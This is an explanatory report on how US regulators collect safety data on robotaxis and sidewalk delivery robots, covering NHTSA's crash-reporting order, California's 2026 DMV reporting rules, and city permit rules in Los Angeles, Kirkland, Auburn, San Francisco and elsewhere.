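Carmakers have complained about the reporting burden from the start. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), argued that a single five-day report would remove the need for an update on the tenth day, and NHTSA made that change in 2025. When the order came up for renewal, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) asked for five business days instead of five calendar days. NHTSA refused, since a company can always file early.

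NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours to prepare, and that the 2025 changes reduced the annual total from 31,319 hours to 19,208. It puts the labor cost at about $2.4 million a year, which averages roughly $22,000 for each of the 110 companies it expects to cover, though companies with big fleets bear a much larger share. The alliance and the Texas transport department raised concerns about the estimates. But even if the true cost were five times higher, it would be small compared with the cost of developing a robotaxi.

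The industry has a better argument about data quality. Reports filed in a hurry contain more mistakes, and too many trivial reports can make the important ones hard to find. In *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, Marsh (2026), who heads a small firm called Robo Shepherd, wanted NHTSA to exclude fender benders and any crash in which somebody hit a stationary vehicle. The remaining reports would cover events that the automated system contributed to, failed to prevent or could have mitigated.

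This would make the totals easier to interpret, but each company would have to judge its own software before deciding whether to report a crash. NHTSA defines crashes broadly to avoid such judgments. A stationary robotaxi can also be at fault, for example when it has stopped in a live lane for no good reason. NHTSA acknowledged this in 2026 but still excluded minor crashes of this kind, saying that "fender bender" reports seldom lead to anything it can act on.

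Consumer Reports, the nonprofit product-testing organization, thinks the larger problem is crashes that go unreported to NHTSA. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), it accused many companies of drastic underreporting and criticized NHTSA for scaling back the requirements without fixing this. A year later, it mainly criticized the definition of notice, under which a company must report the crashes it learns of but has no duty to look for them. Consumer Reports (2026) cited two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't designed the program to transmit crash data. Ford learned of a death in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after the crash, and of one in Philadelphia a month after the crash,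 when the board's investigators called.

Consumer Reports gave no estimate of how many crashes are missing, but NHTSA's description of the data supports its case. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a carmaker with good data links may report more crashes than a rival because it hears of more. The better-informed company then looks worse. Consumer Reports proposed that any manufacturer able to receive data from its cars, or to monitor how they perform, be required to identify and report crashes. This would close the gap in Ford's case, though a company could still avoid the duty by not building the capability. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, replying that it already includes information from any source.

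The two sides are partly arguing about different vehicles. A robotaxi company monitors its own fleet and usually knows of a crash at once, so the notice rule leaves out few robotaxi crashes. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, who may not mention that the system was on. For robotaxis, the thresholds are the more serious problem because they exclude harmless contact and near misses.

### What the public can't read

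NHTSA publishes the reports every month, without exact dates or full vehicle identification numbers. A company can ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD), and the written narrative of the crash. To redact the narrative, the company must put brackets around the words it wants to hide and send NHTSA a justification. If the request is filed properly, NHTSA keeps those words out of public view until its chief counsel rules on it.

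NHTSA sees the full text, but redaction hides parts of it from everyone else who might use it, including researchers and state regulators. The agency can't share the hidden parts with state governments. The three redacted fields are also the ones that best explain a crash. Without them, a reader may know that a robotaxi hit a fixed object at night, but not why, or whether the car should have been driving there.

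Most companies hide little in their crash reports, but Tesla redacted every narrative for most of a year, the only driverless operator to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. In May 2026 it released all 17. Most of the crashes were not the software's fault, though Electrek found a few of them worrying. Two happened in Austin while a remote worker was driving the car, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported. A reader of the redacted reports could easily have blamed the automated system for those two, so the redactions didn't serve Tesla especially well.

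Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9 percent of its driver-assistance crash reports, and the software version and ODD field in virtually all of them, according to a separate analysis by Electrek. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost no narratives, which makes it hard to believe that an ordinary account of a crash on a public road contains trade secrets. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to presume that such accounts are public and to grant exceptions rarely.

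Companies can also claim confidentiality for what they tell NHTSA afterward. On March 3, 2026, the agency asked Tesla for more data on eight reported incidents. Six days later, Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its reply secret (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

### The 2026 renewal

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it collects information from the public on this scale. OMB approved the SGO for three years on March 6, 2023. Two days before the approval was due to expire, NHTSA published a request for comment on an "extension". By late May it was asking for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had lapsed. A lapse could matter in court, because nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid OMB number. Companies kept filing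 reports, and NHTSA's public data ran through May 15.

NHTSA received 14 comments, four of them from one person. Most supported keeping the order, and most also asked for changes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) called it the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind. Others asked for mileage figures, near misses, independent verification of the reports, or an end to reporting on Level 2 cars. NHTSA rejected all these requests and left the order unchanged. It argued that verification would delay reports that are most useful while the evidence is fresh, and that Level 2 reports had informed many investigations.

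On May 26, 2026, NHTSA opened a final 30-day period for comments to OMB on its request for another three years of approval. It is unclear whether OMB has approved the request. NHTSA also plans to write the order into permanent regulations, and it told commenters they could press for larger changes then. If the regulations aren't ready by April 24, 2028, the agency will have to extend the order again or let the duty to report expire.

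## What should be reported when nothing is hit?

Suppose a robotaxi freezes in front of a fire station and keeps a fire engine from leaving for ten minutes. The person harmed most may be a mile away, waiting for help. The company doesn't have to report this to NHTSA under the Standing General Order (SGO), which covers only crashes. The order also doesn't require a report when a car stalls on streetcar tracks or runs a red light without crashing.

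Crashes are also slow to reveal faults. A car that runs red lights will usually get through the intersection without hitting anything, so a regulator that receives only crash reports may not learn of the fault until someone has been hurt.

For more than a decade, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked companies to count "disengagements", the times a test car switched from automated to human control because of a failure or a safety concern. In April 2026 the DMV replaced that count with several narrower reports and gave police a form for recording a driverless car's traffic violations. The new system covers much that the SGO misses, but it requires the least reporting on the robotaxis that already carry the public.

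### Counting the times a person took over

Under California's old rules, every company with a testing permit reported its disengagements once a year. *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50* required a plain-language account of each disengagement. The company also had to state whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started it, and how many miles each car drove each month.

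Miles per disengagement is an unreliable way to rank companies because it depends on where they test and when they tell drivers to take over. Suppose two companies test identical software for 100,000 miles each. The first drives downtown at rush hour and tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, which they do 100 times, or once every 1,000 miles. The second uses wide suburban roads and tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks likely. They take over five times, or once every 20,000 miles. By this measure, the second company does twenty times better, although its software is the same and its instructions are more dangerous.

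Under the old definition, a takeover was reportable if the technology had failed or if "the safe operation of the vehicle" required it, and each company decided for itself whether safety had required it. In its reasons for the 2026 rules, the California DMV described the old requirement much more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that followed the definition closely could report far fewer disengagements than one that followed the DMV's description.

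California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) announced the last batch of reports and warned that they are not designed for comparing companies. Two months later, the DMV dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

Companies also stopped having to file disengagement reports when they moved from testing to deployment, where the public was most exposed. In their final year, the reports covered 9 million test miles, nearly half of them driven without a test driver aboard to take over. Waymo alone averaged about 22 million miles a year in California between 2023 and September 2025, and it did not have to report disengagements for the miles it drove under its deployment permit.

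### What companies report now

The California DMV's new testing rules and its deployment rules assign different reports to different permits:

| Report | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Deployed Level 3 car | Deployed robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | Monthly | No | Quarterly | No |
| Vehicle immobilization | No | Monthly | No | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No | No |
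| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly | Quarterly |

A **system failure** is a malfunction, in the automated driving system (ADS) or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its share of the driving. The company reports it only if the person in the driver's seat took over in response, so the row is blank for robotaxis, which have nobody there. The company must report the failure even if a simulation suggests that the takeover was unnecessary. Each report gives the time, a location accurate to about 11 meters, and a cause, such as software, hardware, weather or construction.

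This definition is tighter than the old one, but the company still has to make a judgment. Suppose a test car steers toward a lane that a road crew has coned off, and the driver grabs the wheel. If a sensor had failed, the takeover is reportable. But if every component worked and the software misread the cones, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and that its driver was being cautious. The rule also covers "degraded" performance, so the DMV could reasonably insist on a report. If it doesn't, the new count may leave out bad decisions by software in good working order, the failures a regulator most needs to know about.

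A **vehicle immobilization** happens when a driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane, can't continue, and must be retrieved or driven away by a person at the scene or a remote driver. The company reports how long the car was stuck, what staff tried, and how the car was moved. It must also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or a police or fire station, interfered with an emergency scene, stopped on rail tracks, or was stuck within 50 meters of another of the company's cars. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, welcomed the questions about emergency responders and rail when it commented on the draft rules.

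The definition of an immobilization depends on how the stop ends and sets no minimum time. A car that blocks a lane for one minute before a remote driver steers it away counts, but one that blocks the lane for forty minutes and then drives off by itself does not. It is less clear whether a stop counts when a remote worker's advice gets the car moving again. The definition seems to exclude that case because nobody retrieved or drove the car, yet the list of ways a car may have been moved includes a command from a remote assistant. A car that breaks down and pulls over to the curb does not count, because it isn't in a travel lane.

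The rules don't require reports to state the cause of an immobilization. In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. A report on a car stranded this way could be identical to a report on one stranded by a software fault. A 2024 California bill, published by LegiScan, would have required a written description of each immobilization, which would probably have made the difference clear.

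The DMV can calculate immobilizations per million miles because the mileage reports give the miles each vehicle drove in automated mode. The reports don't give the kind of road or the time of day, so the DMV can't tell whether a company's low rate comes from easy routes or good software.

Because NHTSA can't pass on the confidential parts of crash reports, the DMV now also requires companies to send it the full report directly, whatever permit they hold. They must still do so if the federal government rescinds the SGO.

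### Half a second of hard braking

A car that brakes hard for no good reason raises the risk that the driver behind will run into it. Rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to a study of intersections that the California State Assembly cites. Reports on hard braking could reveal a pattern of unnecessary braking before it leads to a crash.

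Companies must report braking by the ADS at more than 5 meters per second squared (m/s²) for at least 0.5 seconds, if it takes at least 3 meters per second (m/s) off the car's speed. A rate of 5 m/s² is about half the acceleration of gravity, and 3 m/s is 6.7 mph. At a steady rate, the speed lost is the braking rate multiplied by the time:

| Braking rate | Time | Speed lost | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
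| 5.1 m/s² | 0.5 s | 2.55 m/s | No, too little speed lost |
| 5.1 m/s² | 0.6 s | 3.06 m/s | Yes |
| 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 3 m/s | Yes |
| 8 m/s² | 0.4 s | 3.2 m/s | No, too short |
| 4.9 m/s² | 3 s | 14.7 m/s | No, not hard enough |

Braking at just over 5 m/s² for half a second slows a car by only about 2.5 m/s, so the speed condition excludes brief braking at rates between 5 and 6 m/s². Above 6 m/s², any braking that lasts half a second also meets the speed condition. The last row shows that a car can slow by 33 mph, almost enough to stop it from 35 mph, without triggering a report.

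Real cars don't brake at a steady rate, and the rule is unclear about how to count a speed decrease when the rate varies. Suppose a car brakes at 5.2 m/s² for half a second and loses 2.6 m/s, then eases to 2 m/s² for another second and loses 2 m/s more. It has lost 4.6 m/s in all, but the rule's wording, a speed decrease "from braking at a deceleration rate that exceeds" 5 m/s², suggests that only the first 2.6 m/s counts. A company that counted the whole decrease would report more events for the same driving than one that counted only the hard braking.

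The rule applies only on roads with a posted limit of at least 35 mph, so it leaves out every emergency stop on a 25 mph street, however hard, where a car is most likely to meet children and cyclists. The threshold keeps the number of reports down, and rear-end crashes are usually worse at higher speeds, but it also excludes much of what a robotaxi does in a dense city.

Limiting the reporting requirement to testing permits leaves out even more. A company applying for its first deployment permit must submit a year of braking events from its test cars, but once it has the permit, it has no continuing duty to report how its deployed cars brake.

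One argument against extending the reports to robotaxis is that a company that feared a high count might tune its cars to brake too gently. Hard braking is often the right response, for example when a child runs into the road. The reports already partly address this because they include what the ADS was braking for, with "no recognized object" as one of the options, as well as how far away it was and how fast the car was closing on it. A regulator could ignore most of the stops for pedestrians and look for a rise in stops with no recognized object. Such a rise would also show up sooner in a deployed fleet, which drives far more miles than a test fleet.

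### A ticket without a fine

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*).

Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead. The California State Assembly's paper gives January 1, 2026, as the starting date, but the correct date is July 1, 2026, for both testing and deployment, as set in the regulations that took effect on April 28.

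The officer must have seen the alleged violation and must confirm that the automated system was on, which a required indicator inside the cabin should show. The notice records the violation, date, time, place and license plate. The company has 72 hours after receiving the notice to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the car's driving seemed to endanger others. The DMV can then ask for video and sensor data.

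After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers. The rules don't require the officer to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on the company to forward it. It is also unclear when a company "receives" a notice left in an empty car. The deadline could start when the officer leaves the notice there or when an employee finds it that night. The rules are better when the officer doesn't stop the car, because the officer must then send copies to both the company and the DMV within 72 hours.

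The notice carries no fine. Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Rodriguez that a fine of several hundred dollars wouldn't mean much to a big company, and that keeping score might be enough to motivate it. He thinks the important thing is what happens as a result. The rules set no threshold of notices for restricting a permit, whereas a human driver who gets enough tickets loses their license.

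A notice also requires a police officer to be there, so the police can't issue one if only a parent sees a robotaxi pass a stopped school bus. The parent can complain to the DMV, which can act on any credible report, or even a video posted online, by requiring the company to answer questions and list similar incidents. This power fills some gaps in the routine reports, but only after somebody has noticed a problem.

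### Thirty seconds and two minutes

Driverless car companies must answer their emergency line within 30 seconds, and the line must reach remote staff who know the car's situation. A firefighter standing beside the car must be able to reach them just as fast through a voice device. The staff must be able to immobilize the car, move it as directed, or let the firefighter move it.

When officials declare an area off limits through a geofencing message, the company has two minutes to instruct its fleet, but the rules set no deadline for the cars to leave. An agency that wants to send these messages must first notify the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the necessary information, so a fire department that waits until an emergency to give notice will be too late. The geofencing duty doesn't cover driverless trucks over 10,000 pounds.

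Companies certify all this when they apply for a permit, but no routine report covers how fast they answer calls or clear an area. The DMV would have to learn about a slow response from a complaint.

### San Francisco, replayed

San Francisco did much to shape the new rules. In January 2023, the city's transportation authority described 911 calls about driverless cars that had stopped without warning and blocked lanes for several minutes to hours. These incidents were concentrated on downtown streets, transit routes, bike routes and the 12 percent of streets where more than 68 percent of the city's severe and fatal crashes happen. The authority thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most happened late at night with few people around, and many people wouldn't think to call 911 about a parked car. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV knew of such incidents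 at the time only through social media and the news.

Under the 2026 rules, the company would have to report each car that somebody had to fetch or drive away, whether or not anyone saw it. This improves on counting phone calls. Cars that blocked a lane and then recovered would still go unreported, as would erratic driving that no officer saw. If the rules had applied in August 2023, the reports would also have shown which stops by Cruise's cars blocked emergency vehicles.

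The power outage of December 20, 2025, is a harder case. Traffic signals across San Francisco went dark, and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each. The city's dispatchers phoned the company 31 times about cars in the way, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally.

The SGO would have required a report for these stops only if a crash resulted. Braking and system-failure reports don't apply to deployed robotaxis. That leaves the immobilization report, and the California State Assembly's paper uses the outage as an example of an immobilization. But the same paper notes that the cars eventually finished their trips and returned to the depot. If most did so without a person driving them, most of the 1,593 stops would not count as immobilizations, and the data could show only a handful of events for one of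 the worst robotaxi disruptions in the city's history.

The emergency duties would have helped more. A 53-minute wait is 106 times the new 30-second limit. A geofencing message could have kept more cars from entering the dark area, but it would have done little for a car that had already stopped because it couldn't handle a dead traffic signal.

The figure of 1,593 also shows that every stop of two minutes or more can be counted across a whole fleet. The DMV could improve its rule by requiring that count every month. The count would have to exclude ordinary traffic jams and passenger pickups, but reporting would no longer depend on how a stop ended.

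CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that construction-zone entries led the DMV to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. These entries were unlike either San Francisco case. A deployed robotaxi that enters a closed lane and keeps going has not crashed or become immobilized, so the entry would not appear in any routine report unless a police officer saw it and wrote a notice. The DMV could close this gap by requiring companies to report every entry into a closed road or active work zone. Companies should be able to find these entries using their cars' cameras and location data.

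### Waiting for the first numbers

The new testing reports became mandatory on August 26, 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect, so the first monthly filings were due in the fall. For deployed robotaxis, the first report covers July through September. The rules list September 30 and December 31 among the filing dates but do not specify which applies to that quarter, so Waymo's first immobilization report may not be due until the end of the year.

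The DMV does not appear to have published any of this data as of early December 2026. The rules set deadlines for companies to file but none for the DMV to publish. Companies must also supply a redacted version of their filings, and the public may be able to obtain it under the state's public records law.

The change has probably also left a gap in the record. The last disengagement reports run through November 2025, and the new monthly reports start in late August 2026. Unless the DMV asks for the missing months, it will see test-driver takeovers from those nearly nine months only when a company includes them in a permit application.

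## What must sidewalk delivery robots do to get a permit, and what must they report?

If a delivery robot in Auburn, Washington, knocks over a pedestrian who breaks a wrist, the company has 24 hours to give the police every video recording and log the robot made of the incident. In Kirkland, another suburb of Seattle, the company would only have to include the accident in the total in its next periodic report, which might be most of a year away. It wouldn't have to report the incident to NHTSA in either case.

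Governments therefore learn most of what they know about delivery robots through the cities. City rules cover in detail where a robot may stop and how many robots a company may run, but they are much less thorough about what happens after a robot hits somebody.

### How much the state leaves to the city

Washington is one of the stricter states. A delivery robot there must weigh less than 120 pounds without its cargo, go no faster than 6 mph, and have a remote operator who supports and supervises it. The company certifies its compliance to the state's Department of Licensing, and its registered agent is responsible for any traffic violation the robot commits. Cities can add to these rules. The City of Auburn fines delivery robots $200 per violation, whereas driverless cars in California can't be fined.

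Texas is far more permissive. Its law lets delivery robots travel at up to 10 mph in pedestrian areas and 20 mph along the edge of the road, and cities may regulate them only in ways consistent with the state's rules. A city that wanted to limit robots to 5 mph on its sidewalks would probably need the legislature to act. Uniform rules help companies, since one robot's delivery area can cover two or three towns, but a state legislature is badly placed to judge which sidewalks are too crowded for a robot.

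California has almost no state rules on sidewalk delivery robots. In 2021 a Los Angeles council aide told Shmerling, the editor of a local newspaper, that a gap in state law made the robots legal wherever a city had no program to regulate them. That still seems to be true. A Glendale councilman complained in LAist's *Delivery bots* that the robots "just appeared out of nowhere", and Serve Robotics notified Long Beach and began operating there while officials were still working on their rules. The same gap allows California cities to set strict rules, as San Francisco has done.

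### From nine robots to five hundred

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) allows companies to test sidewalk delivery robots, though its deleted paragraphs show that the supervisors first drafted an outright ban. According to San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices*, a permit lasts 180 days, with up to two 90-day extensions, and covers at most three robots. The whole city can have nine at a time. Robots may go no faster than 3 mph, and a human operator must stay within 30 feet. Opponents can appeal a permit to the supervisors, and the company can't run its robots until the appeal is over.

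The 30-foot rule makes a delivery business close to impossible, because the company must pay someone to walk behind the robot, and that person could deliver the food without it. The rule is reasonable for a test program, but making it permanent would amount to a ban.

Kirkland also starts small but gives companies a way to grow. Under the City of Kirkland's *Regulation of Personal Delivery Devices* (2023), a company first gets a six-month pilot in up to four separate areas, each covering no more than 5 percent of the city's land. The robots must then stop while the public works director reviews complaints, accidents, fines and how often city staff had to step in. The company can apply for a yearly permit only after this review. Because the robots have to stop, the company must argue for bringing them back, rather than critics having to argue for removing them.

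Kirkland also requires a robot that comes within 25 feet of a person to sound a signal and move to the right within five seconds. At 6 mph, though, a robot covers 25 feet in less than three seconds, so it could hit someone while still complying with the rule. For the rule to work at that speed, the distance would have to be at least 44 feet, and longer if the person were walking toward the robot.

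Auburn has no robot permit as such. The company needs a business license and insurance, and it must send the city engineer its planned routes, road crossings, hours and daily number of deliveries at least once a year. It must also notify the state's Department of Services for the Blind, and either write to residents along the route or hold public events for them. Auburn's main control is over conditions. Robots may not run:

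- in freezing temperatures, lightning, dense fog or sustained winds of 20 mph
- when an inch of snow lies on the route, or an inch of rain is falling per hour
- in a school zone while children are present
- on sidewalks less than five feet wide
- within 50 feet of another delivery robot on the same side of the road

The city wrote much of the operational design domain (ODD) for sidewalk delivery robots, whereas a robotaxi company proposes its own ODD and the regulator reviews it. Under the spacing rule, the pileup of Coco robots in Chicago would have been a violation whether or not anybody was hurt.

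The Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT)'s *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) require companies to get a permit and renew it every year. It costs $10,000 for up to 50 robots and $20,000 for more. A robot may weigh up to 100 pounds and travel at up to 5 mph on sidewalks and 15 mph on roads. The company needs $1 million of liability insurance, a $100 bond for each robot, a staffed operations center in the city, and a plan for reaching older people and people with disabilities. It must also list the names and locations of its remote operators and prove that it has trained them.

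A company may base up to 75 robots in each of three areas, defined by neighborhood council boundaries, and can add three more areas that score low on the city's equity index. If the 75-robot limit also applies in the added areas, the fleet cap is 450 robots. Serve has more than 500 robots across 40 Los Angeles neighborhoods, according to the Miami Herald. The two figures are compatible because robots can travel beyond the area where they are based, some may be based outside the city, and LADOT's general manager can approve more. The published cap is therefore a poor guide to how many robots residents should expect.

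LADOT has more freedom to change or end its permits than California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has with robotaxi permits. It can change any condition at any time, and a company that objects can only give up its permit. It can also end a permit at any time, giving the company ten business days to remove its robots from the streets. Robotaxi companies can demand a hearing, but LADOT's rules don't provide one. One clause lets LADOT change the speed limit "based on collision and injury data", which makes sense if the department has that data.

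Washington, D.C. allows faster robots than Los Angeles. *Personal Delivery Devices*, from the District Department of Transportation (DDOT), sets limits of 10 mph and 90 pounds without cargo. At 10 mph, a robot has four times the kinetic energy it would have at Los Angeles's sidewalk limit. The robots must always yield to pedestrians and stay on sidewalks, crosswalks and alleys, so companies can't use the road to go fast.

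Chicago licenses the robots as an experiment, using an emerging-business permit for ventures that fit no existing license and tailoring the conditions to each one. *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022), from the Chicago Mayor's Press Office, described a "small-scale" pilot with two-year, nonrenewable permits. The city's business department licensed Coco in November 2024, and Serve started in September 2025. By May 2025 the council was considering a longer permit term for Coco. The department told McDevitt, a local reporter, that this would give the company and the city more time to test whether the business was viable.

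The robots must now stop in May 2027 unless the council acts. Meanwhile, CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reported in December that Serve was entering three more neighborhoods with 48,000 residents. Each expansion makes the pilot harder to end, because more restaurants and customers would lose a service they use. Kirkland's design avoids this by stopping the robots first and limiting where they can expand.

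Japan and South Korea have national rules. Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has let companies run remotely operated small vehicles on sidewalks at up to 6 km/h (3.7 mph) without a permit, as long as they first notify the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police. The commission can order a company to stop if it breaks the rules. Since November 2023, South Korea has required outdoor robots to pass a safety certification before they can use sidewalks, and their operators must carry insurance. Robots of up to 500 kilograms (1,100 pounds), eleven times the Los Angeles limit, can be certified.

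A national certification means each city doesn't have to evaluate the same robot. Los Angeles staff see a demonstration vehicle before they approve a permit, and Kirkland relies on the pilot, but neither city requires a safety case like the one the DMV requires for a robotaxi. Cities still need local rules, because a certified robot that stops reliably may be too wide for a particular sidewalk.

### The live feed in Los Angeles

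Los Angeles gets more routine data than the other cities, through the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), a common format that companies' and cities' computers use to exchange messages. LADOT created MDS for rental scooters, and the nonprofit Open Mobility Foundation now maintains it.

The company must register each robot through MDS before deploying it and keep the required information available to the city at all times. The city publishes its parking boundaries and no-parking areas in a form that the company's software can read. It can also declare a "special operations zone", for example to limit the number of robots on a crowded street. Companies therefore learn of changes without waiting for a letter, and can't easily claim that they weren't told.

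The robot rules still show their origins in scooter regulation. They require companies to protect the health of "riders", although nobody rides a delivery robot, and some pages of LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices Version 1.0 Permit Application* carry the heading of the city's scooter permit. Abandoned scooters were mainly a parking problem, and the robot rules also deal mostly with parking. A robot that sits still for more than an hour is parked, which is illegal on a sidewalk. Sitting still for an hour or less is "dwelling", which is legal unless the robot obstructs people or stops somewhere like a corner, a curb ramp or a bus stop.

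Location data can show that a robot stayed on a curb ramp, but not that someone in a wheelchair had to go into the street to get around it, or that the robot knocked a child over and drove on. The city has to learn about these events from the company or from someone who saw them.

The public can't see the live data. LADOT classes messages about individual robots as confidential and withholds them from public-records requests, and police need a court order, subpoena or similar legal process to get them. There is good reason to keep this data private, since each trip ends at a customer's front door. But a monthly total of collisions wouldn't expose any customer. The rules allow the city to publish data that companies provide but don't require it to.

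### One broken wrist, six cities

In Los Angeles, companies that operate personal delivery devices (PDDs) must report "any collisions involving a PDD and any form of traffic or property". "Traffic" probably includes pedestrians, though the wording fits a collision with a car better. The list of required reports doesn't mention injuries, even though the Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT) reserves the right to set speed limits based on them. The list isn't exhaustive, so LADOT could ask for more.

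Los Angeles also sets no deadline for reporting a collision, though its permit application requires companies to file a detailed report on community outreach every quarter. A company could therefore follow the written rules and tell the city about its public meetings before it reported an injury. LADOT can revoke a permit and refuse a new one for at least a year if it suspects dishonest reporting, but without a deadline it is hard to call a report late.

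Auburn's rule is much stronger. It applies to any personal injury, and the 24-hour deadline starts at the incident, not when the company learns of it. The rule also covers incidents a robot was merely "present for", so if a cyclist swerves around a robot and hits a parked car, the police should get the video. Video is better evidence than a form filled in by the company because investigators can check for themselves what the robot did.

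Auburn's rule also has a gap. The company must hand over whatever the robot recorded, but the city, unlike California with its robotaxis, doesn't require it to record anything or keep the footage. Kirkland's rules could even lead a company to delete video of an accident, because to get a permit there it must swear not to gather or store data beyond what navigation and delivery require. An exception for collisions would fix this with little loss of privacy.

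The only accident data Kirkland asks for is the number of accidents, reported at the end of the pilot and then once a year, and it doesn't define "accident". But it also asks for the miles that robots traveled each week in each pilot area, so it can calculate accidents per mile. Los Angeles collects the distance of every delivery and could do the same. In this respect the two cities' rules are better than the federal order, which doesn't require mileage reports.

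Kirkland also has the advantage of not relying entirely on the company. People can complain to the city using the phone number and email address painted on each robot, and the city logs each complaint's date, nature and outcome. The director can then compare the log with the company's own count. In Washington, D.C., robots carry the company's contact details, and DDOT asks people who see dangerous driving to use them, although it also takes concerns directly. Los Angeles robots also carry the company's details, but residents can file a request through the city's 311 system, and the company must resolve it there.

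San Francisco has the broadest reporting requirements. Every month, a company must tell two city offices about collisions with people, vehicles or street furniture, along with malfunctions, tampering, public complaints and any violation of the operating rules. It must also hand over all the data from its tests, including location data and photographs. There is no minimum level of injury or damage, so even brushing someone's sleeve would probably have to be reported. Unfortunately, the city with the best reporting rule allows only nine robots, which will produce very few incidents to learn from.

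Companies in Washington, D.C., must report any incident that damages property or injures a person or animal. The District Department of Transportation's public summary gives no deadline for reporting. In Chicago, the permit terms require companies to report injuries, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. The residents' petition asks the city to publish its safety and accessibility findings, which suggests that residents can't see what the companies have reported.

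A city writing its first rules could combine the best parts of these without requiring much that companies don't already do somewhere. It could adopt Auburn's 24-hour deadline and video requirement for injuries, San Francisco's monthly list for all other incidents, and Kirkland's mileage reporting and independent complaint line. The main burden would fall on the city, which would need someone to read the reports.

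### Getting a stuck robot out of the way

A dead robot in the middle of a sidewalk is a small nuisance to most people, but it can force a wheelchair user to turn back. The cities set very different deadlines for moving one:

| City | Time to retrieve the robot | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| Kirkland | 30 minutes | The company learns of the problem |
| Auburn | 1 hour if it blocks the way or creates a hazard, otherwise 48 hours | The company learns of the problem |
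| Los Angeles | 2 hours | The city notifies the company |

When the deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. In Los Angeles, the two hours begin only when the city calls the company, although companies often watch their robots over live video and may know at once that one has stopped. If the robot obstructs pedestrians, the company breaks a separate rule, but that doesn't start the two hours.

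Kirkland charges a robot company at least $1,500 each time police, firefighters or other city staff have to remove one of its robots, which gives the company a reason to send its own people quickly. Los Angeles bills the company for staff time and storage, which may be less than the company would spend to send someone. Auburn protects emergency responders from liability if they have to disable a robot.

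None of these deadlines covers a report like the one California requires when a driverless car gets stuck in traffic. Kirkland comes closest, because its director counts the city's interventions and the company reports its equipment failures. San Francisco would receive monthly reports of malfunctions. Elsewhere, a robot could repeatedly block the same curb ramp, and the city would know only if people kept complaining.

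### Pilots, pauses and overdue reviews

Several cities reconsidered delivery robots in 2025 and 2026, and money was often a large part of the discussion. In September 2025, Los Angeles council member Hernandez (2025) pointed out that the city had not reassessed its program's results or fees since adopting it. In October the council's transportation committee backed a review, with instructions for LADOT to cover fees, advertising, operations and enforcement (Los Angeles City Council, *Transportation Committee Report relative to assessing the Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) program*, 2025). Hernandez's motion mentioned effects on pedestrians and disabled access, but the instructions don't list injuries or collisions.

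LAist reported that the council should receive the review later in 2026. LADOT does not appear to have published it as of early December. In June, the Los Angeles City Council also asked for a report on using the robots' data to help manage city assets (*Adopted Budget Recommendation*, 2026). The data could be useful, since a robot that travels the same sidewalk every day may be good at finding broken pavement. Using it would also give the city a financial interest in the robots whose safety it regulates.

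The fee in Los Angeles is low. A company with 500 robots would pay $20,000 a year, or $40 per robot. Neighboring West Hollywood now takes $4 per robot per day from advertising revenue, or $1,460 a year for a robot that operates every day. According to Hot 105's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, the city puts this money, along with its fees and fines, into a fund for accessible sidewalks.

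West Hollywood's new contract also penalizes companies when robots violate accessibility rules or leave their permitted area. With these penalties, the city may act on small problems that Los Angeles would let pass. The city adopted this arrangement after a pilot. City of West Hollywood's *Consideration of an Ordinance Establishing Regulations for Personal Delivery Devices* (2025) presented the pilot's results to the council at the same meeting as the proposed ordinance. Chicago will face the same decision by May 2027.

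Culver City is at an earlier stage. Its council approved a one-year pilot of delivery robots on August 10, 2026, under service agreements with the companies, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026).

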